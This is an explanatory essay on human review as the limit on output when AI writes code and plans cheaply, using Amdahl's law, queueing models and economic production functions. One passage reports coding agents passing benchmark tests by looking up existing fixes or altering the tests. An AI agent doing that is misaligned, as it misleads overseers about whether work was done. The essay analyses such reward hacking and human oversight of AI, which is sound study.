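# Human review as the limit on output when AI generation is cheap

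## How proposing became cheap while checking stayed costly

Review means deciding whether to accept a proposal, send it back or reject it. Editors review manuscripts, and programmers review changes to the code they share. People used to need hours or months to produce a proposal, and a reviewer could usually keep up by spending a fraction of that time. AI systems now produce code, proofs, bug reports and plans in minutes. Where a person still has to approve each one, that person's time can become the bottleneck, the stage that limits how much the whole process produces. This is clearest in software, because AI tools arrived there early and programmers' tools log nearly every step.

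### The path of a code change

Suppose a user of a calendar program asks for reminders that adjust to local time when she travels. Her request goes into an issue tracker, where developers list and discuss the work they want done, and one of them takes it on. He edits a separate branch of the code, saves his edits in bundles called commits, and then opens a pull request (PR), a proposed set of changes that others can inspect. Reviewers comment, he revises, and eventually someone merges the request, which means accepting it into the shared code. The traveller gets her reminders later, when the project packages its recent changes as a release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes this as the typical sequence on platforms such as GitHub, where many projects keep their code.

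Companies differ in how much approval they require. Google requires a review for almost every change, and its book chapter on the practice describes three parts of approval. Another engineer confirms that the code does what its author claims and that a colleague can understand it. An owner of that part of the codebase agrees that the change belongs there. Someone with a company qualification in the programming language checks style and good practice. In most reviews, one person covers all three. In *Modern Code Review* (2018), Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues studied about nine million changes at Google and found that over 80% needed at most one round of comments and corrections.

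The reviewer of the calendar change has to establish that a nine o'clock reminder goes off at nine in Lisbon, including in the week when the clocks change. The reviewer also has to check that the change fits the system. If the program already converts time zones somewhere else, a second conversion routine may eventually give different results from the first. The change must also solve the right problem, which nobody can determine from the code alone. The traveller may take medicine at fixed intervals, for example, and want some reminders to stay on home time. Google's checklist for reviewers, reproduced in freeCodeCamp's *What Google Taught Me About Code Reviews*, includes similar checks, such as whether the change belongs in this codebase, whether its behaviour is good for users, and whether the code could be simpler. Much of the evidence is outside the change. *Code Review as Decision-Making*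 (2025) lists issue trackers, requirements databases, team chats and test reports among the places a reviewer has to look.

### What a team gets from review

Formal code review goes back to a 1976 paper by Fagan on code inspections at IBM, which involved preparation, an inspection meeting and follow-up, and could take up to three percent of a project's effort. Today's version is lighter. Reviewers read the change in an online tool when they have time, without a meeting. Developers still give finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code, but there is less evidence than one might expect that reviewers find many. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, outcomes, and challenges of modern code review*, classified hundreds of review comments at Microsoft and found that they dealt less with defects than developers and managers had expected. When Sadowski and colleagues surveyed 44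 Google developers about a recent change, two said that the comments had revealed a bug. The sample is small, and most changes presumably contain no serious bug, so a low count per change does not show that the reading was wasted.

Review also spreads knowledge of the code. An early Google employee who introduced the practice told Sadowski and colleagues that its main aim was to make developers write code that others could understand. A second aim was for more than one person to know each piece of code. Developers in their first year at Google received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues, which fits the idea that review is partly teaching.

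*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents supersede human inspection, citing human reviewers' weak record of finding deep bugs. The same record can also support keeping human review. A machine may well find the fault in the time-zone code, but if no colleague has read the change, only its author knows how the calendar now handles time zones, and if a machine wrote it, possibly nobody does.

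### Why reviewers used to keep pace

The software engineer Addy Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, attributes the balance between writing and reviewing code to luck, because experienced engineers happened to review code faster than their junior colleagues wrote it. Armin Ronacher makes the same observation in the essay *The Final Bottleneck*, but adds that changes often sat in a queue until somebody picked them up, so review could feel slow even when reviewing took less work than writing.

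Google's figures from 2014 to 2016 show that reviewers could comfortably keep up with the code being written. The median developer wrote about three changes a week and reviewed four, and the median change altered 24 lines. Half of all changes got through the whole process in under four hours, including waiting time. Developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing, less than a tenth of a forty-hour week. Google was unusually quick. Sadowski and colleagues cite median approval times of 15 to 20 hours for three Microsoft projects, and a median change of 263 lines at the telecoms company Lucent. They also cite earlier studies in which larger changes waited longer and drew fewer useful comments. Review therefore kept up partly because changes were small and partly because people wrote code slowly, and a tool that produces long changes quickly weakens both conditions.

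### Three generations of coding tools

Demirer and colleagues sort the tools into three generations, which differ in how much work a machine does before a person looks at it.

The earliest kind is autocomplete. GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, was the first such coding assistant to be widely used. It suggests the next few lines as the developer types, and the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. The reviewer then receives an ordinary pull request from an author who has seen every line and can explain why it is there.

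From early 2025, developers could describe a whole programming task to a coding agent and watch as it edited several files, ran the code and corrected its own errors. Demirer and colleagues call these agents synchronous. The developer approves the edits and stays responsible for adding them to the codebase, so the developer now does some of the reviewing before a colleague opens the pull request. The colleague depends on how carefully the developer reviewed the edits.

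Asynchronous agents work alone. On 19 May 2025 GitHub introduced one that developers can assign an issue to, as they would a colleague. It starts up on a remote machine, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs tests and opens a draft pull request. Then it notifies the developer, who can merge the result or ask for revisions. The reviewer may be the first person to read any of the code, and there may be no human author to ask about it. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can work either way, so the difference between the two kinds of agent depends more on how closely someone supervises the task than on the product.

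With each of the three generations of tools, people step in later in the process, but none of the tools automates the final decision. Demirer and colleagues estimate that developers who had adopted all three made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases.

### The asymmetry

Once a team has an agent running, the effort of producing another proposal falls towards zero, since it takes only a few sentences of instruction and some computing time. The effort of judging it does not fall in the same way, because a person still has to read the change, gather the context and take responsibility for the decision.

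Let *g* be the cost of generating a proposal and *r* the cost of a human judgment on it. Generating and judging *n* proposals costs *n*(*g* + *r*). As *g* approaches zero, the total approaches *nr*, and better generation cannot reduce it below that. This is a case of Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part took.

The effort of review, *r*, can still change. Good tests and small changes lower it, and a sprawling change that nobody can explain raises it. Osmani uses agents to sort incoming pull requests on his open-source projects and reports that this has changed how he spends his time. But *r* does not fall automatically when *g* does, and better tools may be unable to reduce part of it. *The Final Bottleneck* argues that a machine cannot take responsibility for what a company ships, so as long as somebody must, that person has to understand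 what the machine made.

Verification can be easier than generation, as people often object, and still be the bottleneck. Suppose ten agents each need an hour to produce a change, and one reviewer needs fifteen minutes to judge it. Checking a change is four times faster than producing one, but ten changes arrive every hour and the reviewer can judge only four. Whether review is the bottleneck depends on how many changes arrive and how many hours reviewers have, as well as how long each check takes.

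The claim also holds better for some tasks than for others. Factoring is the standard example in its favour. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) describes multiplying two 1000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second. A computer can do the check, so even a large number of proposed factorizations would take no human time to review.

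The AI researcher Jason Wei writes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that for some data-processing programs, following another person's code and confirming that it works takes about as long as writing it oneself. Some tasks take longer to check than to propose. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people takes years.

Wei notes that preparation can make a task easier to check. With a thorough set of tests (small programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected result), a developer can check a solution quickly without reading all of it. How much this helps depends on whether the tests capture what people want, and the Qwen Team (2026), which builds Alibaba's Qwen models, doubts that they do. In *The Verification Horizon*, the team argues that reliably verifying a coding agent's work, once easier than producing it,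 has become the harder problem, because every test is a proxy for what someone wants, and that person often cannot spell it out until they see a counterexample. The team found tests that checked something other than the stated task, and some that required a typo as the correct output.

Agents also passed tests without doing the work, for instance by looking up the existing fix or altering the tests. SWE-bench is a benchmark built from real software problems. On three versions of it, the rate at which a model resolved tasks in these ways fell from 28.57% to 0.56% after the team filtered out poor tasks and monitored the model's behaviour.

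These results come from training, where a model is rewarded for passing a test and so learns to exploit any gap in it. An ordinary office probably sees a milder form of that problem, but the point about unstated intentions still applies fully. The calendar change would pass all its tests if reminders followed local time, but the traveller would still get her medicine reminder at the wrong hour.

### Why AI safety researchers care

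Many proposals for keeping advanced AI under control assume that people can judge work they could not have produced themselves. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, AI safety researcher Jan Leike states the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. If a model writes an entire codebase, Leike says, people will struggle to find the subtle bugs in it. If a second model flags a suspected bug, deciding whether it is real is much easier than finding it would have been. Each judgment then takes less work, but a supervisor still has hundreds to make if the model flags hundreds of suspected bugs.

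Eric Drexler's open agency model divides the work this way. It is an alternative to the single powerful agent, pictured in much writing on AI risk, that both forms plans and carries them out. In Drexler's model, generative models produce a variety of plans on request, and other systems criticize and compare them. After a plan is chosen, task-focused agents carry it out in small steps, within budgets and deadlines, while independent monitors report back so that people can revise it. Drexler compares this to the way institutions already handle large projects. His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* assigns the choice among plans to humans, with AI systems advising them on problems and trade-offs.

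The arrangement's safety therefore depends on people having the time and resources to make that choice. Drexler expects a system in routine use to discard most of the plans it generates, which works only if rejecting a plan takes little effort. If decision-makers don't have time to compare plans, they can let them wait or approve them without understanding them. In the second case, the roles are still formally separate, but human approval no longer works as a check between planning and action.

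Drexler answers that the critics should remove weak plans before a person sees them, and that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. He also expects AI to often remove bottlenecks that look binding. In software, for example, he expects models to deliver code with a mathematical proof that a computer can check. Such a proof settles whether the code meets its specification, but somebody still has to decide whether the specification is right. Under his model, people would also make fewer decisions than they do with a queue of pull requests, since one approved plan covers many small actions, but each decision would be larger. His examples of suitable tasks include building a factory and developing a drug, and comparing two plans for either takes far longer than reading 24 lines of code.

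## The arithmetic of a fixed checking capacity

The gain from AI generation depends on how much of the work was generation and how much spare time reviewers have. The arithmetic for the first factor comes from computer design. In the 1960s, engineers hoped to build faster computers by having many processors work on a problem at once. Amdahl (1967) pointed out that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary production runs were data-management housekeeping, which apparently had to run one step after another. A special-purpose machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Amdahl concluded that the housekeeping would limit such machines to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one, however many processors shared the rest of the work.

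The 1967 paper contains no equations. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, sets out the formula for Amdahl's law, and it takes only a few steps to derive. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a new tool makes part of it *s* times faster. If that part used to take a share *p* of the time, it now takes *p*/*s*. The rest still takes 1 − *p*. The speedup *S* is the old time divided by the new time:

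*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero, and *S* approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − *p*).

In a ten-week software project where writing code takes three weeks, *p* is 0.3. A tool that writes code ten times faster cuts those three weeks to a day and a half, so the project takes 7.3 weeks and is 1.37 times as fast. If the code appeared instantly, the project would still take seven weeks, which is 1.43 times as fast. Doubling the writing speed saves a week and a half, half the most that any writing tool could save.

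After the tenfold speedup, writing takes only 4% of the shorter project. A team that measures this share after the speedup can see that even faster writing would save little time, but can't tell from the share how much time the speedup saved.

### How firm is the 30%?

The consultancy Bain is the usual source for a share of around 30%. Its *Technology Report* (2025) estimates that writing and testing code takes about 25% to 35% of the time from initial idea to product launch, so writing alone takes less. The estimate comes from surveys of developer teams of roughly 2,000 to 20,000 people at companies that sell software as an online service. Bain's *Beyond Code Generation* (2024) gave a figure of about half for writing and testing, but that is a share of developers' working time, so both estimates can be right.

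Surveys that define coding narrowly find that developers spend much less time on it. In *Time Warp* (2025), Kumar, Goel and colleagues asked 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 how they had spent the previous week. Coding took about 11% of it and code review about 5%. Only 8% of invited developers completed the survey, and Microsoft was pushing security work at the time. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), 21 developers reported spending 29% of their week writing code, 14% debugging and 10% running tests. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites two industry surveys that put coding at 16%, and another study that puts it above 60% by including related work such as debugging.

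| What the share counts | Share of time | Speedup if this part becomes ten times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding alone, Microsoft developers' week | 11% | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Writing and testing, idea to launch, low estimate | 25% | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| Writing and testing, idea to launch, high estimate | 35% | 1.46 | 1.54 |
| Writing and testing, developers' working time | 50% | 1.82 | 2.00 |
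| Coding with debugging and similar work | 60% | 2.17 | 2.50 |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from differing definitions. Only the estimates that cover the whole period from idea to launch are suitable for judging how soon a product ships, because a developer's account of the week leaves out the days when a change is waiting for someone. Even those estimates describe only one type of company. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* relies on Bain's range but cautions that the evidence does not support a universal ceiling on productivity.

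### Finishing sooner and finishing more

Amdahl's law is about latency, the time one job takes from start to finish. A team with a steady stream of jobs also cares about throughput, the number it finishes per week. People can work on different jobs at the same time, so a reviewer can read Monday's change while its author writes Tuesday's. The slowest stage therefore determines the team's throughput.

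Suppose the writers on a team can produce ten changes a week and the reviewers can judge fifteen. The team finishes ten. If writing becomes ten times faster, the team finishes fifteen, a gain of 1.5 times compared with 1.37 for the ten-week project. But if the writers use all their new capacity, they submit a hundred changes a week and the review backlog grows by 85 a week. If the reviewers could judge only ten changes a week, faster writing would not increase throughput at all.

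Test Double's *AI tooling may have solved coding, but not solutions delivery* traces this reasoning to *The Goal*, a 1984 novel by Eliyahu Goldratt. In Goldratt's theory of constraints, speeding up any stage but the slowest only adds to the unfinished work waiting at the slowest stage. In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Wang (2026) warns of a worse result in chip design, where agents can generate more variants than engineers and testing tools can inspect, so that fewer changes are accepted even as the number of candidates rises.

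### Moving people from writing to review

The example above has separate writers and reviewers, but in many teams the same people do both. Suppose each change takes six hours to write and two to review, and every change passes. Ten people working 40 hours a week have 400 hours, enough for 50 changes, with 300 hours spent on writing and 100 on review. Now suppose an agent cuts the writing time to half an hour per change.

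If everyone can review, a change takes 2.5 hours of work instead of eight, and the team finishes 160 a week, 3.2 times as many as before. It now spends 320 of its 400 hours on review. Amdahl's law applies again, with working hours in place of elapsed time. Writing was 75% of the work and became twelve times faster, which gives the 3.2-fold increase.

If only certain people may review, and their 100 hours were already full, the team still finishes 50 changes. The writers need just 25 hours to produce them and have 275 left over. Every two of those leftover hours that the team can turn into competent review add a finished change. The tool can therefore more than triple output or leave it unchanged, depending on who is able to review.

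Review may also take longer. If everyone can review but each review takes four hours instead of two, a change takes 4.5 hours in total and output rises to only 1.8 times its level before the agent. At 7.5 hours per review, the gain disappears. With a fixed group of reviewers, doubling the review time halves output to 25 changes a week, fewer than the team managed before it had the agent. Real teams fall somewhere between these two cases, and economists describe that range with an elasticity of substitution. Rejected changes also increase the hours spent per approved change.

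One practitioner interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) said that reviewing an AI-assisted implementation by hand typically took three to four times as long as generating it, which is close to the ratio in the example. This ratio compares two stages of the same task, so it does not show whether review takes longer than it did before AI.

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice about changes in how they spent their time. In the second survey, 82% reported spending less time writing code. Reviewing was the only one of six tasks for which the average answer did not indicate less time. These answers are impressions of total time, so a developer who now reviews more changes could give the same answer while spending less time on each.

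### Waiting for a reviewer

Changes can wait a long time even when reviewers have enough hours on average, because changes arrive unevenly and reviewers cannot carry unused hours over to busy days. In the simplest model of a queue, changes arrive at random, one reviewer handles them, and review times vary randomly around an average. If the reviewer is busy for a share *u* of the time, the average time from submission to the end of review is 1/(1 − *u*) times the average review time.

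To see why, let *W* be that average time, measured in review times, and let *L* be the average number of changes in the system. A new change waits for the reviews of the *L* changes ahead of it and then for its own, so *W* = *L* + 1. By Little's law, the average number of items in any stable queue equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays. Here the arrival rate per review time is *u*, so *L* = *uW*. Substituting gives *W* = *uW* + 1, so *W* = 1/(1 − *u*).

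A reviewer who spends 40 hours a week on two-hour reviews can handle 20 changes. If 16 arrive each week, *u* is 80% and the average change takes five review times, or ten working hours. If arrivals rise by 15%, to 18.4 a week, *u* becomes 92% and the average more than doubles, to 12.5 review times, or 25 working hours. At 22 changes a week, the reviewer still finishes only 20, and the backlog grows by two every week.

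The model assumes that changes arrive independently and that nobody holds back changes because the queue is long. It assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. It also assumes that the reviewer works steadily and has no other duties, and that the load stays the same long enough for the averages to settle. Agents can easily violate the first assumption, because a developer who leaves ten of them running overnight may submit ten changes together in the morning.

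Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the average wait before a review begins:

wait = *u*/(1 − *u*) × (1 + *c*²)/2 review times

Here *c*² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their mean. In the simple model it is 1. If every review took the same time, it would be 0 and the average wait would be half as long. For uneven arrivals, an approximation replaces the 1 in the formula with the same ratio for the gaps between arrivals. If arrivals come in bursts and that ratio is 4, the average wait at 80% load rises from four review times to ten.

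Bartolucci and Vivo focus mainly on errors that get past the reviewer and come back later as extra work. In one of their examples, people need an hour on average to do a task by hand. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of the drafts come back for repairs, which brings the average to 51 minutes. That is still quicker, but the occasional long repair delays every task behind it. If one task arrives every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without. Adding the work itself brings both routes to about 93 minutes, so the longer wait cancels the time saved. At higher loads the AI route is faster overall, because the manual team is close to its limit and any saving in working time matters more. The numbers are illustrative, and the outcome depends heavily on how long the repairs take.

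Reviewers can also keep a queue short by checking less. In the same model, every minute spent on one draft delays all the drafts behind it, so a busy reviewer sensibly checks only those that seem likely to be wrong. In one calculation, when risky drafts become more common, the reviewer's threshold for checking rises from an 11% chance of error to 33%, so the reviewer checks less when more drafts need it.

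Most teams have several reviewers, and in theory changes get through faster if those reviewers share a queue. With two reviewers at 80% load, the average change would take 2.8 review times with a shared queue and five with separate ones. But in *Group versus Individual Review Requests*, Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues (2026) studied about 66,000 changes to Mozilla's Firefox browser and found almost no difference in speed between requests to a group and requests to a named person. One possible reason, suggested by research on shared queues, is that people leave shared tasks for a colleague to pick up. The changes that groups reviewed did cause fewer faults later.

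Reviewers' workload seems to matter in practice, though not everywhere. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) cites a study of the browser engine WebKit in which reviews took longer when reviewers had more of them waiting. Microsoft cut review times by 14% to 21% with a tool that steered changes towards people with fewer open reviews. Ericsson evaluated a similar tool on 47 changes, found no gain and decided not to introduce it.

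### When the job grows

Gustafson objected to the way people used Amdahl's formula. At Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, a machine with 1,024 processors had run three physics simulations more than a thousand times faster than a single processor could, although 0.4% to 0.8% of the work was serial. For a problem of fixed size, the formula allows a speedup of only about 110 to 200. Gustafson argued that people with a bigger computer run a more detailed simulation, while serial steps such as loading the program take as long as before. Gustafson therefore thought it more realistic to hold the running time fixed and let the problem grow.

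A software team could do the same. With a tool that writes code ten times faster, it might keep its ten-week cycle and produce ten times as much code in the three weeks of writing. The old process would have needed 37 weeks to produce that much code, so the speedup is 3.7 instead of 1.37. Shi (1996) argues in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* that the two laws are identical, and the example is consistent with this. Writing would have taken 81% of the old time on the larger project, and Amdahl's formula with that share also gives 3.7, so the dispute is about which job to measure.

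For this to work, everything except the writing has to take as long for a large release as for a small one. That may be roughly true of planning meetings or a marketing launch, but somebody has to read every change. If review took one of the other seven weeks, ten times as much code would need ten weeks of review, and the cycle would stretch to 19 weeks. The team would still get more done per week than before, but it would spend most of its time on review.

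*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models this difficulty by assuming that the human effort of specifying, dividing, checking and correcting work each grows in proportion to the size of the task. Better agents reduce the human effort per decision, in one simulation from 0.84 units to 0.36, but doubling the work still doubles the effort. Liang concedes that this result essentially restates the assumption of proportionality. The assumption could fail if automated tests or proofs do the checking, or if agents learn what a person wants during a task. Liang thinks Gustafson's argument holds for routine work, where agents let people take on more in the same time.

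### When review speeds up, or was never the problem

Review time may itself fall. *The End of Code Review* argues that human review is no longer worth the 10% to 15% of developers' hours it takes in large organisations, now that machines can scan every change. In the team of ten, cutting review from two hours to one raises the gain from 3.2 times to 5.3 times, and if the reviewers are a fixed group, it doubles their output. The effect on waiting is larger. For a reviewer at 92% load, the same cut reduces the load to 46%, and the average time a change spends waiting and in review falls from 25 hours to less than two. These savings last only if the shorter review still catches the errors that would otherwise return as repair work.

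In other teams, review was never the slowest stage. The Microsoft developers surveyed by Kumar and colleagues spent more than twice as much time on communication and meetings as on code review, though that average can hide a few senior people who do most of the reviewing. iStart's *AI coding runs into real-world limits* quotes a newer Bain report's point that business teams also have to generate demand, and operations staff have to deploy and support the results, at the engineers' pace. If customers and managers ask for only 50 changes a week, the team of ten will finish 50 however quickly it reviews. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, however, uses Amdahl's law to explain why human code review became a new bottleneck at the company.

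### What to measure

Test Double advises teams to measure the whole path from request to release before deciding which stage is the constraint. Time stamps at each handover show what share of the total time, including waiting, is spent on writing. Wang proposes the time to an accepted change as the main measure of progress, which keeps a team from counting a fast draft as finished work.

If review is the bottleneck, changes pile up waiting for review while the people who test and deploy run short of work. A backlog of approved but unreleased changes suggests that the bottleneck is at a later stage, and developers waiting for something to build suggest a lack of demand. A team can also test this by moving a few developers from writing code to reviewing it for a month. If review was the constraint, the number of approved changes should go up.

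Tracking the backlog over time helps to distinguish overload from ordinary queueing. A backlog that keeps growing means more work is coming in than reviewers can handle. A long but steady one may come from uneven arrivals at high load, or from reviewers having other things to do. Teams can rarely tell which from existing records. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) found that the median first response usually came within eight hours. In a sample of slower cases, reviewers explained the delay only 2% of the time, mostly by saying they had been busy with something else. A team therefore needs to know how many hours its reviewers have available, as well as when they responded.

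Bartolucci and Vivo recommend recording all the human time each task takes, including later corrections, and examining both its average and how widely it varies. They also recommend measuring how heavily loaded the team was before it adopted AI. Tracking changes after approval is especially useful when review times fall. If the number of later faults stays level, review has probably become more efficient, but if it rises, reviewers may be approving changes they have not properly read.

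## Economic models of machine output that needs human review

In the team of ten, faster writing more than tripled output or left it unchanged, depending on who was able to review. Economic models cover the cases in between. They also differ in what they assume about unchecked AI output. Some assume it has no value, some that it feeds into a later step that someone does check, and others that it goes into use and does damage.

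### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues divide software production into six layers: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each layer combines the output of the one below into fewer, larger units, as when a developer gathers several commits into a pull request. Combining them takes additional effort for review, coordination and design decisions.

Let *x* be the output arriving from the layer below and *e* the effort that goes into the current layer. The current layer's output *y* is then

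*y* = [*α* · *x*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*) · *e*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Economists call this a CES function, for constant elasticity of substitution. The weight *α* lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the layer relies on its supply from below. The elasticity *σ* measures how easily one input can replace the other. If *σ* is close to zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and extra code without extra review effort adds nothing. If *σ* is above 1, a large supply of code can mostly replace the missing effort.

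The effort *e* can come from a person, an AI tool or both:

*e* = *Bk* + min(*a*, *φh*)

Here *k* is the time a developer spends doing the work directly, and *B* is how much an AI tool multiplies the output of that time. The AI's own output is *a*, and *h* is the time the developer spends reviewing it. The term min(*a*, *φh*) is the smaller of *a* and *φh*, so AI output counts only to the extent that someone has reviewed it.

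The number *φ* is the amount of AI output that one hour of review makes usable, measured in units of what a developer produces in an hour without AI. If *φ* is 4, an agent produces 40 units and the developer has five hours for review, only 20 units become usable. Raising the agent's output to 80 units would not change that, but a sixth hour of review would make four more units usable. *φ* rises when AI output needs less checking. If *φ* falls below 1, an hour of writing yields more than an hour of reviewing, and the developer may as well do the work without AI.

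The model allows for three kinds of help from AI. In augmentation, the person still does the work but gets more done per hour, as with autocomplete, so *B* is greater than 1. In partial automation, the AI does the work and a person reviews it, so *φ* is positive but finite. In full automation, *φ* is infinite and that layer needs no human time.

A tool can automate work at one layer and augment it at another. In this scheme, autocomplete only augments writing code. Supervised agents partly automate code and files, and augment work on commits and pull requests. Autonomous agents can partly or fully automate all four of those layers. None of the tools helps with projects or releases, so people must still do the work at those two layers even when pull requests are fully automated.

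### How much of a gain gets through

Suppose AI multiplies the output of one layer by *A*, and people put the same effort into the next layer as before. Replacing *x* with *Ax* in the CES function and dividing the new output by the old gives the pass-through, the gain that survives at the next layer:

new output / old output = [*θ* · *A*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*)

*θ* measures how strongly the layer's output responded to supply from the layer below before the gain. If *θ* is 0.5, then 1% more code raised the next layer's output by about 0.5%.

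When *σ* is below 1, *ρ* is negative, so *A*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero as *A* grows. For unlimited output from below, only the other term remains, and the pass-through reaches a ceiling of

(1 − *θ*)^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1))

With *σ* = 0.25 and *θ* = 0.5, doubling the code raises the next layer's output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and even unlimited code can't raise it further than that. With *θ* = 0.9, the layer depends much more on code and less on people, but unlimited code still raises output to only 2.15 times its original level.

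| Elasticity *σ* | Ceiling if *θ* = 0.5 | Ceiling if *θ* = 0.75 | Ceiling if *θ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.59 | 2.15 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 64 | 1,000 |
| 1 or more | none | none | none |

The ceiling is very sensitive to *σ*. At *σ* = 0.5 the pass-through formula becomes 1/((1 − *θ*) + *θ*/*A*), which is Amdahl's law with *θ* as the share of the work that speeds up. In the team of ten, writing was 75% of the work and became twelve times faster. With *θ* = 0.75 and *A* = 12, the formula gives the familiar 3.2-fold increase at *σ* = 0.5, a 1.59-fold increase at *σ* = 0.25, and no increase when *σ* is close to zero. The last case matches the team with a fixed group of reviewers already fully occupied.

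### Why the point of entry matters

A gain in code passes through five more layers before it reaches a release, and each layer reduces it. With *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25 at every layer, unlimited code would raise output by 59% for files, 32% for commits, 20% for pull requests, 14% for projects and 9% for releases. The first layer after the gain reduces it the most, which is typical when *σ* is below 1.

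A tool that helps at a later stage avoids some of these losses. By the same arithmetic, a tool that did nothing for coding but raised the output of pull requests by 20% would increase releases as much as one that made code unlimited. Tripling the output of pull requests would raise releases by 30%, compared with 9% for tripling the output of code. A team that wants more releases may gain more from a modest improvement in review than from a much better code generator.

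### Where the numbers come from

Demirer and colleagues chose the values 0.75 and 0.25 because these best reproduced how the gains from autocomplete shrank between code and releases. Autocomplete suited this purpose because it acts only on the first layer. They assumed the same *θ* and *σ* at every layer, so they had two numbers to fit to five observed gains. They call the production function highly stylized and treat the result as suggestive.

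They then applied these values to supervised agents, as if the agents only wrote code. The model underpredicted the gains in files, commits and pull requests by roughly two-thirds. They attribute the gap to agents also helping directly at those layers. That is plausible, but direct help could explain an excess at any layer, so the agents' results don't independently test the estimate.

The formula holds human effort at all later layers fixed. The paper acknowledges that this is a significant simplification, since developers who spend less time writing code will move some of that time elsewhere, but the full problem has no closed-form solution. If effort at every later layer doubled along with the code, releases would double too. The ceiling therefore applies to an organisation that cannot or does not move people into the later stages. An organisation can also end up below the ceiling if machine-written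 changes take longer to review, because the same hours then cover less work.

The developers in the data could shift their time, and their effort at each layer included coordination and design as well as review. The estimate of 0.25 therefore describes how quickly gains shrink on the way to a release better than it measures how well code substitutes for review.

### Weak links

The reasoning is older than generative AI. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described production as a series of tasks whose success rates multiply. He called this the O-ring theory, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a product needs ten steps and each succeeds nine times in ten, the product works about 35% of the time. Making one step perfect raises that to only 39%, because each of the other nine still fails one time in ten.

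Kremer used the theory to help explain why incomes differ so much between countries. In 2011, Charles Jones developed a related account in which an economy's weakest links limit its output. Aghion and colleagues applied similar reasoning to AI in 2019 and showed that if automated and human tasks are complements (each is worth little without the other), fully automating some of them yields only a finite gain. Jones and Tonetti (2026) continue this work in growth theory. Demirer and colleagues apply the argument to the successive stages of one process rather than the tasks of a whole economy, which lets them compare the gains at each stage.

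### Checking only the last step

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) also use Kremer's multiplication in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, but they drop the requirement that someone review AI output at every stage. In their example, a data scientist defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. An AI can do the three middle steps in a row, and the data scientist checks only the report. The paper calls such a run of steps a chain.

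If the report is wrong, the AI has to redo the whole chain. Let *t* be the time a person needs to prompt the AI and check one attempt, and let *q* be the AI's chance of success at each step. A chain of *n* steps succeeds with probability *q*^*n*, so it takes an average of 1/*q*^*n* attempts and *t*/*q*^*n* of human time. The time needed to check an attempt doesn't depend on the number of steps in the chain.

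Suppose *t* is one hour. If the AI succeeds at each step 95% of the time, handling the three steps separately takes the data scientist 3.2 hours on average, and chaining them takes 1.2 hours. If the AI succeeds half the time, separate handling takes six hours and chaining takes eight. Chaining therefore reduces checking when the success rate is above about 58% and increases it below that.

Giving the AI a step that a person would do faster can also save time overall. Suppose the data scientist could fetch the data by hand in half an hour, while supervising the AI on that step alone would take an hour. If the AI is 95% reliable at each step, fetching by hand and having the AI chain the other two steps takes 1.6 hours, compared with 1.2 for the full chain.

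The order of the steps also affects how long a job takes. In one of the paper's examples, a person needs five units of time to do a step by hand and one to manage an AI attempt. The AI always succeeds at the easy half of the steps but succeeds at the hard half only one time in ten, so the person does the hard steps by hand. With ten steps, the job takes 30 units if easy and hard steps alternate, because the person has to check the AI's work five times. If the easy steps come first, one check covers all five and the job takes 26 units.

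Firms may also choose a chain that needs more checking. In another example, a short step requires an expert, while a less skilled worker can do a long routine step. At first the firm uses AI only for the routine step, and as the AI improves, the number of attempts per success falls to about 1.3. At that point, it becomes cheaper to chain both steps and have the less skilled worker check the result. The chain succeeds only 16% of the time, so the worker now needs about six attempts for each success. Time spent managing the AI rises almost fivefold, but the total cost stays level because the firm no longer pays the expert. The number of attempts then falls quickly as the AI improves further.

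Compared with the layered model, a chain removes human review from every step except the last, but unreliable steps offset some of that saving because the person has to check the final result repeatedly. The saving also depends on two strong assumptions, that the person can recognise a failed attempt and that checking the report takes the same time whether or not the AI also fetched the data. A wrong data source may be obvious in the data but invisible in a polished report. If so, the person must either trace the earlier steps, which takes longer as the chain grows, or accept some faulty reports.

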